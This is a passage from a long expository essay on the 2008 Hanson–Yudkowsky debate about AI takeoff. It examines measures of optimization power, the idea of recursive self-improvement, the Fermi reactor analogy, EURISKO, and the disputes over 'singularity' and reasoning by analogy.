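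Dividing by resources gives odd results, however. An exhaustive search through 1,024 options scores 10 bits for 1,024 trials, or about a hundredth of a bit per trial. A single blind guess averages 1.4 bits, which makes it about 150 times as "intelligent" as a method that always finds the best option. Yudkowsky recognised the difficulty within days of the October post. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but an 80-bit target is a trillion times as rare as a 40-bit one, and he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. He admitted the division was only a rough way of telling people to pay attention to resources. Hanson had objected that one should ask how output changes as each input changes, as economists do with a production function.

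Dividing optimization power by time alone has a different problem, because a faster clock raises the score. When someone suggested measuring it in bits per second in a 2012 discussion, *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power*, the objection was that a desk calculator running a billion times faster would be more useful for arithmetic but no more intelligent. By late October Yudkowsky had added the requirement that intelligence work across many domains, which excludes the calculator but leaves open how to count domains.

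It was also unclear whose power the number measured. A commenter the others called Will described two identical computers buried on the Moon, running the same software, only one of which has enough energy nearby to dig itself out. The two will have very different effects on the future. Another commenter pointed out that a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account gains more power than Einstein had. Nominull complained that, by this measure, cutting off a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky, who had distinguished power from intelligence, replied that it would make him less powerful.

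He told Will that this was why he wrote of optimization "processes" rather than "optimizers". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of engineers. This broad notion is useful for thinking about danger. If a machine wipes out humanity, it doesn't matter whether philosophers would call it intelligent, and what its surroundings allow it to do matters as much as its software. But a number that describes a machine together with its energy supply, its tools and the economy behind it is a poor measure of how good the machine is at designing a better one.

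### Legg and Hutter's alternative

Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had published a measure in 2007 that rates an agent rather than an outcome. They imagined placing the agent in every environment that a computer program could generate. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, with the total reward limited to between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum:

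$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

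This measure handles Goetz's example, because a program that only moves numbers towards zero will fail in most environments. Speeding up a calculator doesn't raise its score, since the formula doesn't include computing time. But for the same reason, Tyler's complaint applies here too, because an agent that decides by a huge exhaustive search is not penalized for the computation it uses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment.

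The problem of choosing a baseline recurs here because the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In a suitably designed language, a bizarre environment could have a one-bit program and so supply up to half of the total score. Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, took up this problem in December 2008 in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008), which showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. He also adapted the measure to simpler, finite machines and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version, which led him to propose a less abstract measure.

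Legg and Hutter's formula is a better definition of general ability than the bits measure, since it is based on what an agent would achieve across many tasks. But nobody can calculate an agent's score from a single achievement, as they could by counting bits, and this was the main appeal of the bits measure.

### The search for a general theory

Fifteen years after Yudkowsky's posts, mattmacdermott (2023) returned to the problem on LessWrong in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, taking Claude Shannon's theory of communication as the model. "Information" was a vague word before Shannon, and afterwards engineers could measure it in bits in any setting. mattmacdermott asked whether the same could happen to "optimisation" and reviewed several candidate measures. The post ended with the search still open for a measure that would use utilities, rather than just a ranking, without being too sensitive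 to oddities such as the utility of the worst outcome.

Three months later, *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) formalized a list of desirable properties and proved that no measure can have all of them. It presented this result as evidence against looking for a counterpart to Shannon's theory, and described a new proposal by Scott Garrabrant that drops part of one requirement.

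Three reasonable requirements for a measure of an agent's optimization power conflict with one another. First, multiplying all of the agent's utilities by the same positive number should not change its measured power, because it changes none of the agent's choices. Second, the power should be zero if all outcomes are equally good, because there is then nothing to optimize. Third, a tiny change in the utilities should change the power only slightly. But multiplying the utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers brings them arbitrarily close to being equal. The second and third requirements then force the power toward zero, while the first keeps it constant, so a measure that satisfies all three must be zero in every case.

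The bits measure avoids this by violating the third requirement. Achieving the best of 1,024 outcomes counts as 10 bits even if it is only slightly better than the rest, but as zero bits if all the outcomes are equally good. Ignoring how much better an outcome is may be acceptable when the aim is to detect an optimizer, but it is a serious omission when the outcome is a new AI and the question is how much faster that AI will design the next one.

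### Power as an input and as a result

Yudkowsky's June post, which he and Hanson included in the book of their debate, treated optimization power as the input to a design process and better designs as the output. For most of history natural selection supplied the power, and later human minds did. If an AI redesigned itself, the better design would also increase the optimization power available for further redesign, and this feedback was the core of the takeoff argument.

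In June, "optimization power" meant roughly the amount of effective design work going on at a given time, which is something like power in physics, a rate. The October definition scores a finished result, which is something like energy, an amount. Readers confused the two. In a much later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, someone who had just reread it admitted to having thought "sloppily about power vs effort for years".

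Counting bits per year might seem an easy way to convert one into the other, because scores add up over independent tasks. Another commenter there illustrated this with a puzzle that has eight possible states. A robot that always reaches the one solved state scores 3 bits per puzzle, so it scores 6 bits after two puzzles without becoming any stronger. A steady worker could therefore supply a steady number of bits per year.

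But if the work is a long search for one good design, the number of bits per year depends on the problem. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 random designs a year. The best design from the first year typically scores about 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the total number of trials needed, so reaching 20 bits takes about a thousand years. If the design instead consists of separate two-way choices that the laboratory can test one at a time, the same 1,000 tests yield 1,000 bits in the first year. Anyone who wants to use bits as the input in the June argument must first know how much a given amount of effort achieves, which is what the two sides of the takeoff debate disagreed about.

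A score in bits doesn't measure the size of an improvement, which matters when each result is fed back into the process. Suppose a seed AI spends a year testing 1,024 designs for a successor and builds the fastest, which then does the same at its own higher speed, and so on. Every round scores exactly 10 bits, whether the outcome is a fast takeoff, a century of acceleration or almost no change. If each successor is ten times as fast as its designer, the rounds take a year, a tenth of a year, a hundredth and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into less than fourteen months. If each successor is only 1% faster, all the rounds together take 101 years. If the first gain is 1% and every later gain is half the one before, the AI never becomes more than about 2% faster than it was at the start.

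The June argument therefore neither follows from the October definition nor depends on it. One can restate it without the term: design work produces better designers, better designers do more design work, and the process accelerates if each gain makes the next one come sooner. That claim is meaningful, and people who reject it expect different things to happen, but the bits measure gives no reason to believe or doubt it.

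The input sense survived in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* summarises Bostrom's optimization power as the work that people or machines apply to a system to make it more intelligent. In his model, the system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to that power divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. A LessWrong post from October 2014, *What is optimization power, formally?*, called the book's definition empty because it defined optimization power only through the rate of change and recalcitrance.

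The complaint is fair as long as nobody measures the two quantities separately. If a system starts improving twice as fast, one can say either that the optimization power doubled or that the recalcitrance halved, and any growth curve can be explained this way. An independent measure of optimization power, such as hours of skilled research work, would prevent this. One could then compare the hours with the system's improvement to see whether each gain took more work than the last.

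## Recursion in the 2008 argument for a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky used the term **recursive self-improvement** for an AI improving its own ability to improve itself, so that better designs produce better designers. In 2008 he argued that such a process would either stall almost at once or explode. The word "recursive" comes from mathematics and computer science, where it describes a way of defining something and implies nothing about growth.

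### Recursion and feedback

In programming, a recursive function is one that calls itself. This one, in the language Python, calculates the factorial of a whole number, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it:

```
def factorial(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

To find the factorial of 3, the computer needs the factorial of 2, which requires the factorial of 1, which requires the factorial of 0. The second and third lines give that last answer directly. This is the base case, and without it the calls would never end. The computer then works back up and gets 1, 2 and 6. The code is the same at every call, the problems get smaller, and the process stops where the programmer told it to.

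Feedback is a loop in which a process's output affects its later input. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder and the microphone picks it up again. The sound builds to a howl only if it comes back stronger each time, and it dies away if it comes back weaker.

"Recursive self-improvement" describes feedback, in which an AI's improved design improves its next round of design work, with no base case. The word "recursive" still partly fits, because mathematicians also call a sequence recursive if each term is calculated from the one before, and successive versions of an AI would form such a sequence. But the shrinking sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on is recursive too, so a process can be recursive in this sense without growing.

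The word "recursion" misled some readers. In the comments on a December 2008 post, a reader called luzr claimed that the halting problem proved that a recursive takeoff within 48 hours was "completely bogus". But Turing's result about programs in general does not limit how fast one particular AI can improve. On an earlier post, another reader asked whether a mathematical definition of "recursion" in Yudkowsky's sense existed.

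### The phrase before 2008

The idea predates the phrase, as the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns feedback in the development of technology and doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces the subject to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers proposed self-improvement as a topic for the new field of AI. After half a century of failed attempts, the belief that a machine could learn and improve itself indefinitely had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy".

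Yudkowsky had already made much of his 2008 argument on the Extropians list in September 1998, in reply to Hanson. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to "sustain the reaction, or it doesn't". He therefore expected a seed AI to advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power. He wrote that evolution improving humans was "A" being optimized by "B", whereas a seed AI was "C" being optimized by "C". He attributed the difference to "positive feedback", a more accurate term than "recursion".

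Two days later Yudkowsky expressed the difference as an equation, $y' = P(y)$, in which the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. He added that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow it. He meant it only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies.

Toby Ord, in Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. Yudkowsky made it part of the definition of a seed AI in a paper he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this definition as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, and not only its performance. A chess program that learns by playing against itself doesn't qualify, because it gets better at chess but no better at writing chess programs. Other writers have since broadened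 the term. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), some definitions would cover almost any technology in human history, while a recent one requires a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

### The argument from protected designers

Yudkowsky set out the argument on Overcoming Bias in June 2008 and developed it in November and December. It runs roughly as follows.

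1. Any process that produces designs has two levels. The meta level does the designing, and the object level is whatever it designs.
2. For billions of years natural selection did the designing. It produced cats, which are far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that made them, but cats do not change how selection works. The rare products that did, such as sex, began new eras.
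3. Human brains then became designers too. People invented writing and science, which help them think, but they have not used these inventions to redesign the brain.
4. Selection and the brain were therefore "protected". Each kept working in much the same way while its products accumulated. Progress could still accelerate, because one invention opens the way to others.
5. An AI that fully understood its own source code could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing. Machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they do none of the design work.
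6. Better designs would then make a better designer, so the growth curves of the past would be a poor guide to the future.
7. A process like this should either fizzle out or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

An example from December illustrates the fifth step. Suppose someone gives an AI an ordinary programming task, which is to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself. A human programmer who solved the same problem would still have the same memory as before. Hal Finney asked in the comments what "better" meant, since an algorithm might store memories more efficiently but retrieve them more slowly. He also asked whether the change would start a cycle of improvements or only produce a single gain in speed.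 Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge the trade-offs, but this does not establish that one improvement would lead to the next.

The sixth step is the one Yudkowsky marked as a figure of speech. In June he invited readers to take the graph of design effort in and designs out, and "fold the graph in on itself. Metaphorically speaking." He called the whole comparison "mere analogic reasoning". In December he replaced the graph with a chain of differential equations, but said he didn't think anyone could solve such equations to get a realistic description of a self-improving AI. By then, though, he was drawing a firm conclusion from the folding, which was the seventh step's claim that self-improvement either fizzles out or explodes.

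The idea of protection is also less clear-cut than the list suggests. Tim Tyler objected that engineers already use computers to design faster computers. Yudkowsky proposed a good test, which was to ask how much progress in chips would change if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that chip power would double every nineteen months with the older computers and every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen, which would make the loop weak.

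A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, the company could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster, although the physical experiments behind new manufacturing processes mostly would not speed up. Yudkowsky thanked Jed and admitted he had had no idea that chip makers depended so heavily on simulations. The test had turned the question of whether to call chip-making "recursive" into a factual one, and Yudkowsky had probably underestimated the feedback. Yet chips had improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, so feedback can evidently be strong in one part of a process without causing runaway growth, if people and factories limit the speed of the other parts.

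### A wheelbarrow that speeds up

A wheelbarrow shows what folding a graph in on itself does to a curve. Suppose someone starts at the one-metre mark on a road and pushes the wheelbarrow at a constant 0.1 metres a second. The graph of distance against time is a straight line, and after a minute the wheelbarrow is at the seven-metre mark. Now suppose that the speed is always a tenth of the distance, so that it is 0.1 metres a second at the one-metre mark and 1 metre a second at the ten-metre mark. The distance then doubles about every seven seconds, and after a minute the wheelbarrow is at about 400 metres. In symbols, with distance $x$ and time $t$:

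$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 1 + 0.1t \qquad\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1x \;\Rightarrow\; x = e^{0.1t}$$

When Hanson pressed for a definition in December, Yudkowsky explained "adding a recursion" as making the rate of growth depend on what has already accumulated instead of on time. His example was a saver who stops spending the interest on a bond and uses it to buy more bonds.

The loop turns linear growth into exponential growth, but it produces no threshold. If the speed is a hundredth of the distance instead of a tenth, growth is still exponential, and the distance doubles every 69 seconds. If it is a ten-thousandth, each doubling takes almost two hours. Raising the fraction makes the wheelbarrow faster gradually, and there is no value at which its speed suddenly jumps.

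*Why AI may not foom* (2013) makes this point about AI, noting that bank balances also grow exponentially and that people have no trouble keeping up with them. It imagines an AI that matches the world's AI research community in 2080, after eighty years of research. At that pace, the AI adds one year's worth of research to a stock of eighty, or a little over 1% a year, and its software would take more than half a century to double in quality. The calculation assumes that the AI gets no extra hardware and that progress is proportional to the stock of past research. Either assumption could be wrong, but the example still shows that feedback alone doesn't make growth fast.

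Some such loops neither fizzle nor explode. If the wheelbarrow's speed is a tenth of the *square root* of the distance, it reaches 16 metres after a minute. It keeps accelerating without limit, though each doubling takes longer than the last. A range of laws behave like this, so slower growth does not need a precisely tuned one. Yudkowsky could reply that doubling times might be anything from microseconds to millennia, and that only a small part of that range would look gradual to people. But an AI that has just matched its human designers would start near their pace, which is inside that part of the range. Phil Goetz called the claim about fizzling or exploding the most important and controversial in the December post. He wrote that Yudkowsky should work out equations with specific numbers if he wanted to call a takeoff almost inevitable.

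### The nuclear pile

The 2008 argument took its threshold from nuclear physics. Turing had compared minds to atomic piles in 1950, and the mathematician John von Neumann wrote of a "critical size" above which machines might build ever more complex machines. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago.

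When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the reactor. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. That afternoon, Fermi predicted that the next step would make it keep climbing, and it did. With $k$ at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes.

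If 1,000 neutrons start a chain reaction, only two or three are left after 10,000 generations when $k$ is 0.9994, but there are about 400,000 when $k$ is 1.0006. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the first case as just a warm pile of bricks, and attributes the danger to exponential growth, in which the rate of increase is proportional to the current level. But the distance the wheelbarrow covers grows that way too, and it has no threshold because the wheelbarrow never loses ground it has covered. The pile has a threshold because neutrons disappear when atoms absorb them or when they escape, so each generation has to replace the last.

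An AI would usually keep its improvements, just as a wheelbarrow stays where it has been pushed. The comparison with a nuclear pile applies only to the number of new improvements that each new improvement makes possible. If that number is below 1, say 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 10 as progress dies out. If it is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. This is a real threshold, but crossing it would imply a sudden takeoff only if several other things were also true.

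The improvements would have to be similar enough to be counted. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy was "inexact" because a neutron can do the same thing repeatedly, but nobody can apply the same software improvement twice to the same line of code. He thought one might still ignore these differences and ask roughly what the AI's average factor was.

That average would also have to stay above 1. Fermi's pile used up a negligible share of its uranium that afternoon, whereas an AI would probably make the easiest improvements first. Suppose that 100 improvements lead to 120 more, a factor of 1.2, and that the factor then falls by 0.1 each round. The factor starts well above 1 but drops below it after a few rounds, and the process ends with about 835 improvements in all. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states this condition formally: the gain from the loop must make up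 for the growing difficulty of research.

A sudden takeoff would also require short rounds of improvement. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so the generations in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If a round of AI improvement took a week, the same factor would double the rate of improvement in twenty-two years. *Why AI may not foom* criticised the comparison for giving no time scale, and Ord, in Forethought's paper, calls the time each round takes a neglected parameter. A factor of 2 with weekly rounds would be explosive, but the pile gives no reason to expect 2 rather than 1.0006.

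The pile's builders also had warning. Below the threshold, a steady supply of neutrons from outside the chain reaction keeps the radiation at a level proportional to $1/(1-k)$, which is why it settled at a higher level each time they pulled the rod out further. For an early AI, human programmers would be the outside source. If each improvement led to 0.9 further improvements on average, every improvement the programmers made would yield ten in all. At 0.99 it would yield a hundred, so the programmers would notice a slow rise in this factor long before it reached 1. A takeoff without warning requires the factor to jump. Yudkowsky thought it might, because a single insight can open up many others, but that argument does not come from the pile.

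A commenter whom others called Tyrrell asked what the Fermi story established that Hanson would deny. Fermi had a powerful model that predicted what would happen at a particular layer, and Tyrrell thought Hanson was the one claiming to have such a model here. Another reader, who thought Hanson's case was only a rough analogy, agreed that Yudkowsky did not yet have a model that could quantify his own predictions. The story therefore showed that a sudden change was possible, but not that it was likely.

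### Compilers and EURISKO

Yudkowsky also had to explain why programs that already worked on themselves had not led to a takeoff. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster, and it can compile its own source code. The result is a faster compiler, but it still makes the same improvements to any program it compiles. Running it on its own source code again produces an identical copy, so the compiler gets faster only once.

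Yudkowsky noticed an exception. If the compiler normally runs out of time before trying everything, a faster version will find more improvements. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and each gain in speed leads to a further gain one fifth as large, which corresponds to a factor of 0.2 in the pile analogy. The total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%.

EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, was a more serious test. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could modify others, including the ones that did the modifying. It began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases *close to* extremes. It helped to design integrated circuits and won a championship in a war game called Traveller. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and described it as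 more recursive, in one important sense, than humans or natural selection. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements. Lenat pruned its heuristics himself, and eventually could not get it to improve any further.

EURISKO could rewrite much of the part of itself that did the designing, and it still stalled, which is evidence against giving the protected level too much weight. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the general point that a system can modify its own means of improvement without sustained acceleration. Yudkowsky had already accepted this, and said in December 2008 that an AI could also make nearly zero progress. So a takeoff depends on how good the AI is at finding improvements as well as on its freedom to make them.

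Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked "insight", by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. It changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules. Lenat concluded instead that researchers had already found most of the big ideas and that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge, a view Hanson had cited in 1998. Lenat spent the following decades collecting such knowledge in a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky answered that "Lenat's wrong", because Cyc had failed to meet its major goals.

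Their disagreement was real, because Yudkowsky's view implied that a few discoveries could make a program like EURISKO take off, while Lenat's implied that improvement would be gradual however the program was built. Cyc's failure is evidence against Lenat's remedy, but it doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Other researchers couldn't easily check either view against the program itself. According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a LessWrong post, Lenat had turned down requests to release the source code, and his introductory paper left programmers unsure even what the main loop looked like.

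### Evidence from the evolution of brains

Yudkowsky used the pile and the folded graph to argue that a takeoff would be sudden. He relied mainly on evolution to argue that a human-level AI would be on the explosive side of the threshold. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, and building them doesn't seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. Nor did each step towards modern humans take ten times as long as the one before. He concluded that natural selection had improved brains up to the human level, blindly and with roughly constant effort, without running into sharply diminishing returns, and he thought a designer with insight should do at least as well.

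This evidence doesn't depend on the word "recursion", and it counts against the idea that each small gain in intelligence must be exponentially harder to achieve than the last, at least up to the human level. But one reader replied that conditions might have favoured intelligence only for a while, and that people would naturally find themselves descended from the lineage in which that happened. *Why AI may not foom* adds that evolution could also give brains more neurons, more connections and, after the invention of cooking, more energy, while an AI confined to its own computer can improve only its software. Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate design might face diminishing returns where evolution had not.

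He later revised his view of how much the loop mattered. After seeing how much simple systems improved with more computing power, he wrote that AI might gain ability quickly, and even pass human level in interesting ways, well before recursive self-improvement began. People would still be building the systems, and their brains would not have changed, so the designers would still be protected in the 2008 sense. The gains from computing power suggested that rapid progress did not require an AI to rewrite itself, which EURISKO had already done without a takeoff.

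## Hanson and Yudkowsky on which categories to reason with

Yudkowsky argued that an AI might take off suddenly by comparing it to a nuclear pile and to the evolution of the human brain. Hanson compared it to farming and factories. In November 2008 they spent several days arguing about how to choose such comparisons, and especially about the word "singularity", which both had used for at least ten years.

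### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it stops being well behaved, for instance by going to infinity. Yudkowsky's teenage forecast of computing power has one at month 36, because its ever-shorter doubling times add up to 36 months. The formula $36/(36-t)$, which matches those doublings after $t$ months, is undefined at $t = 36$. Exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval, however short, is finite at every date.

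Hanson criticised a later version of the forecast in a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list (1998). He argued that if the speed of progress depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, the tripling of the human population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time of computer hardware in proportion, and it had not. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage only to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the series forever. Without the infinite series, "singularity" no longer had its mathematical meaning.

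Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" for a point past which prediction fails. Yudkowsky later recounted that Vinge had tried to write about a human made more intelligent by a brain-computer link, and that the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Hanson tried to confine the 1998 discussion to Vinge's version, because everyone seemed to have a different singularity in mind and no version got enough criticism to make progress. But Vinge reduced his idea to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable". He counted both hard and soft takeoffs as singularities. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

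By 2008 Hanson was using "singularity" to mean a sudden, lasting rise in the rate of economic growth, or of its nearest equivalent before economies existed. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. He estimated that the next one would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month.

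An event can be a singularity in one of these senses and not in the others. Hanson's monthly doublings involve no infinity, and he was willing to make forecasts about them. In 1998 Damien Sullivan had imagined the opposite case, in which people dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" that no novelist could write about, while an economist sees only a modest increase in national output. Yudkowsky also noticed the problem and parodied it in the style of the King James Bible. In his version, each man has an amateur's grasp of the other fields, trusts his own most, and sees the Singularity according to his profession. The economist expects "a rapid but knowable pace", and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts it above everything else.

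### Abstraction or analogy

Yudkowsky thought Hanson relied on surface similarities, and that reasoning about a new kind of event required thinking about its causes. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of chip power. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against the trend continuing to 2015. But human engineers had produced it, so he saw no reason to expect it to continue unchanged once the engineers were machines that thought a million times faster.

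In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson answered that every way of thinking about a thing ignores some details and keeps others, and that the right details to keep depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head. Someone deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. If a hammer and a mask have similar colours and textures, that is useful to a decorator but not to someone estimating how hard the hammer is to carry. So no feature is deep or shallow in itself. For a broadly capable system that grows by accumulating knowledge, Hanson preferred the categories of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

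Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. Hanson had written that the burden of carrying a hammer in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky answered that a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be very annoying to carry. Anyone who hears this immediately adds shape to the list, because they picture somebody trying to get the pin into the toolbox. He argued that people choose the relevant features by thinking about causes. He also noted that Hanson's examples all assessed the hammer directly rather than inferring anything from the behaviour of other tools, whereas Hanson was drawing conclusions about AI from farming. He wrote that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

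Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's category can't show how widely the gains from AI will spread. Hanson grouped events by their effect, a sudden rise in growth, but events with the same effect can have different causes. Malaria and heatstroke both raise the body's temperature, but a drug that cures malaria does nothing for heatstroke. Similarly, even if AI brings a sudden rise in growth, it doesn't follow that the gains will spread as widely as those from industry. But Yudkowsky also had a favourite category, which included the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and Hanson reasonably asked why anyone should accept it.

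Hanson also held his view less rigidly than the dispute suggests. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before, so a break would be only "one or two bits of surprise". In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he called the past transitions a useful but weak guide, in answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that people with rival comparisons end up playing "reference class tennis". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* goes further than Yudkowsky and suggests that past cases help mainly when they correct a known bias, such as people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take. That seems too strict, since an insurer can set prices from thousands of past claims without correcting any bias, although Hanson had only three or four transitions to work from.

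Yudkowsky doubted that decades of use had tested the parts of growth theory that matter for AI. In one influential paper's model, people get new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, 10 ideas allow 120 combinations and 100 ideas allow 161,700. Yudkowsky saw little evidence that people come up with ideas this way, and he objected that in such models the brain itself never gets faster or better. Hanson replied that every model has unrealistic parts, and that this was no reason to expect more from optimization power, a concept hardly anyone had tested.

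Their exchange about Douglas Engelbart was more productive. Hanson had imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. Engelbart, a computing pioneer, came closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools to help people think, including tools for making better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should do any better.

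Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting", but he also had an argument that required no historical category. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better raises performance by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could make typing and copying easier, but his researchers did most of their work in their heads, where he could change very little. Someone who disagrees can try to estimate the percentage. But the argument does not rebut Hanson's explanation of Engelbart's failure, that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

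### Levels and growth rates

Hanson also tried to translate Yudkowsky's terms into his own. He commented that Yudkowsky seemed to think "meta-level" innovations, which change the design process itself, raise growth rates and "object-level" ones don't. He added that economists already paid close attention to which changes raise growth rates.

Economists distinguish level effects, which are one-off gains in output, from growth effects, which are lasting changes in the rate of growth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% a year. One invention raises output by 10% immediately but leaves the growth rate at 2%. Another adds nothing at first but raises the growth rate to 3%.

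| | Now | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invention | 100 | 122 | 200 | 724 |
| Output 10% higher, growth still 2% | 110 | 134 | 220 | 797 |
| Growth raised to 3% | 100 | 134 | 281 | 1,922 |

The translation works for simple cases. A slightly better plough gives farmers a one-off gain, whereas sexual reproduction, on Yudkowsky's account, made later adaptations come faster. Farming is harder to place. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't thought of it when considering major innovations. He then traced its effects from planting seeds to larger populations, crop surpluses, cities, specialists and writing, and decided that it "may have hit back to the meta level". So an object-level innovation can have a growth effect through its indirect consequences.

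A meta-level innovation can also have only a level effect. Suppose a laboratory makes ten discoveries a year, however many it has already made, and a new research method raises this to twenty. It will never have more than twice as many discoveries as it would have had without the method. But if each year's discoveries add 10% to the existing stock and the method raises this to 20%, the stock doubles about every four years instead of every seven, and the advantage keeps growing. The method is equally "meta" in both cases, but past discoveries help with new ones only in the second. Yudkowsky's AI doesn't fit either row of the table, because its growth rate would keep rising as it improved.

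Hanson had already tested the distinction against history in June 2008, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. He reasoned that if changes to the design process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. But the growth rate seemed to have jumped by similar amounts with humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without causing an industrial revolution. Hanson concluded that an AI able to change its own design might still lack the wisdom to do it usefully.

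Yudkowsky answered in November that he had never thought of deriving such predictions and that output was the wrong thing to measure. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it may replace the old kind and leave *fewer* wolves, because the supply of rabbits is fixed. A LessWrong reader added in *SEQ RERUN: Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that the deeper a change is, the longer it should take to show up. The table gives a mild example, in which the higher growth rate produces only one extra unit in its first year.

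These are fair reasons why Hanson's test might miss a real effect. They also weaken Yudkowsky's case. If the effects of such changes are slow or hard to see, there is little historical evidence for his theory either. A fast takeoff also requires those effects to be quick. Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have other data. Yudkowsky thought he needed less evidence because he was predicting only that progress was unlikely to look gradual.

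### How the two sides described their disagreement

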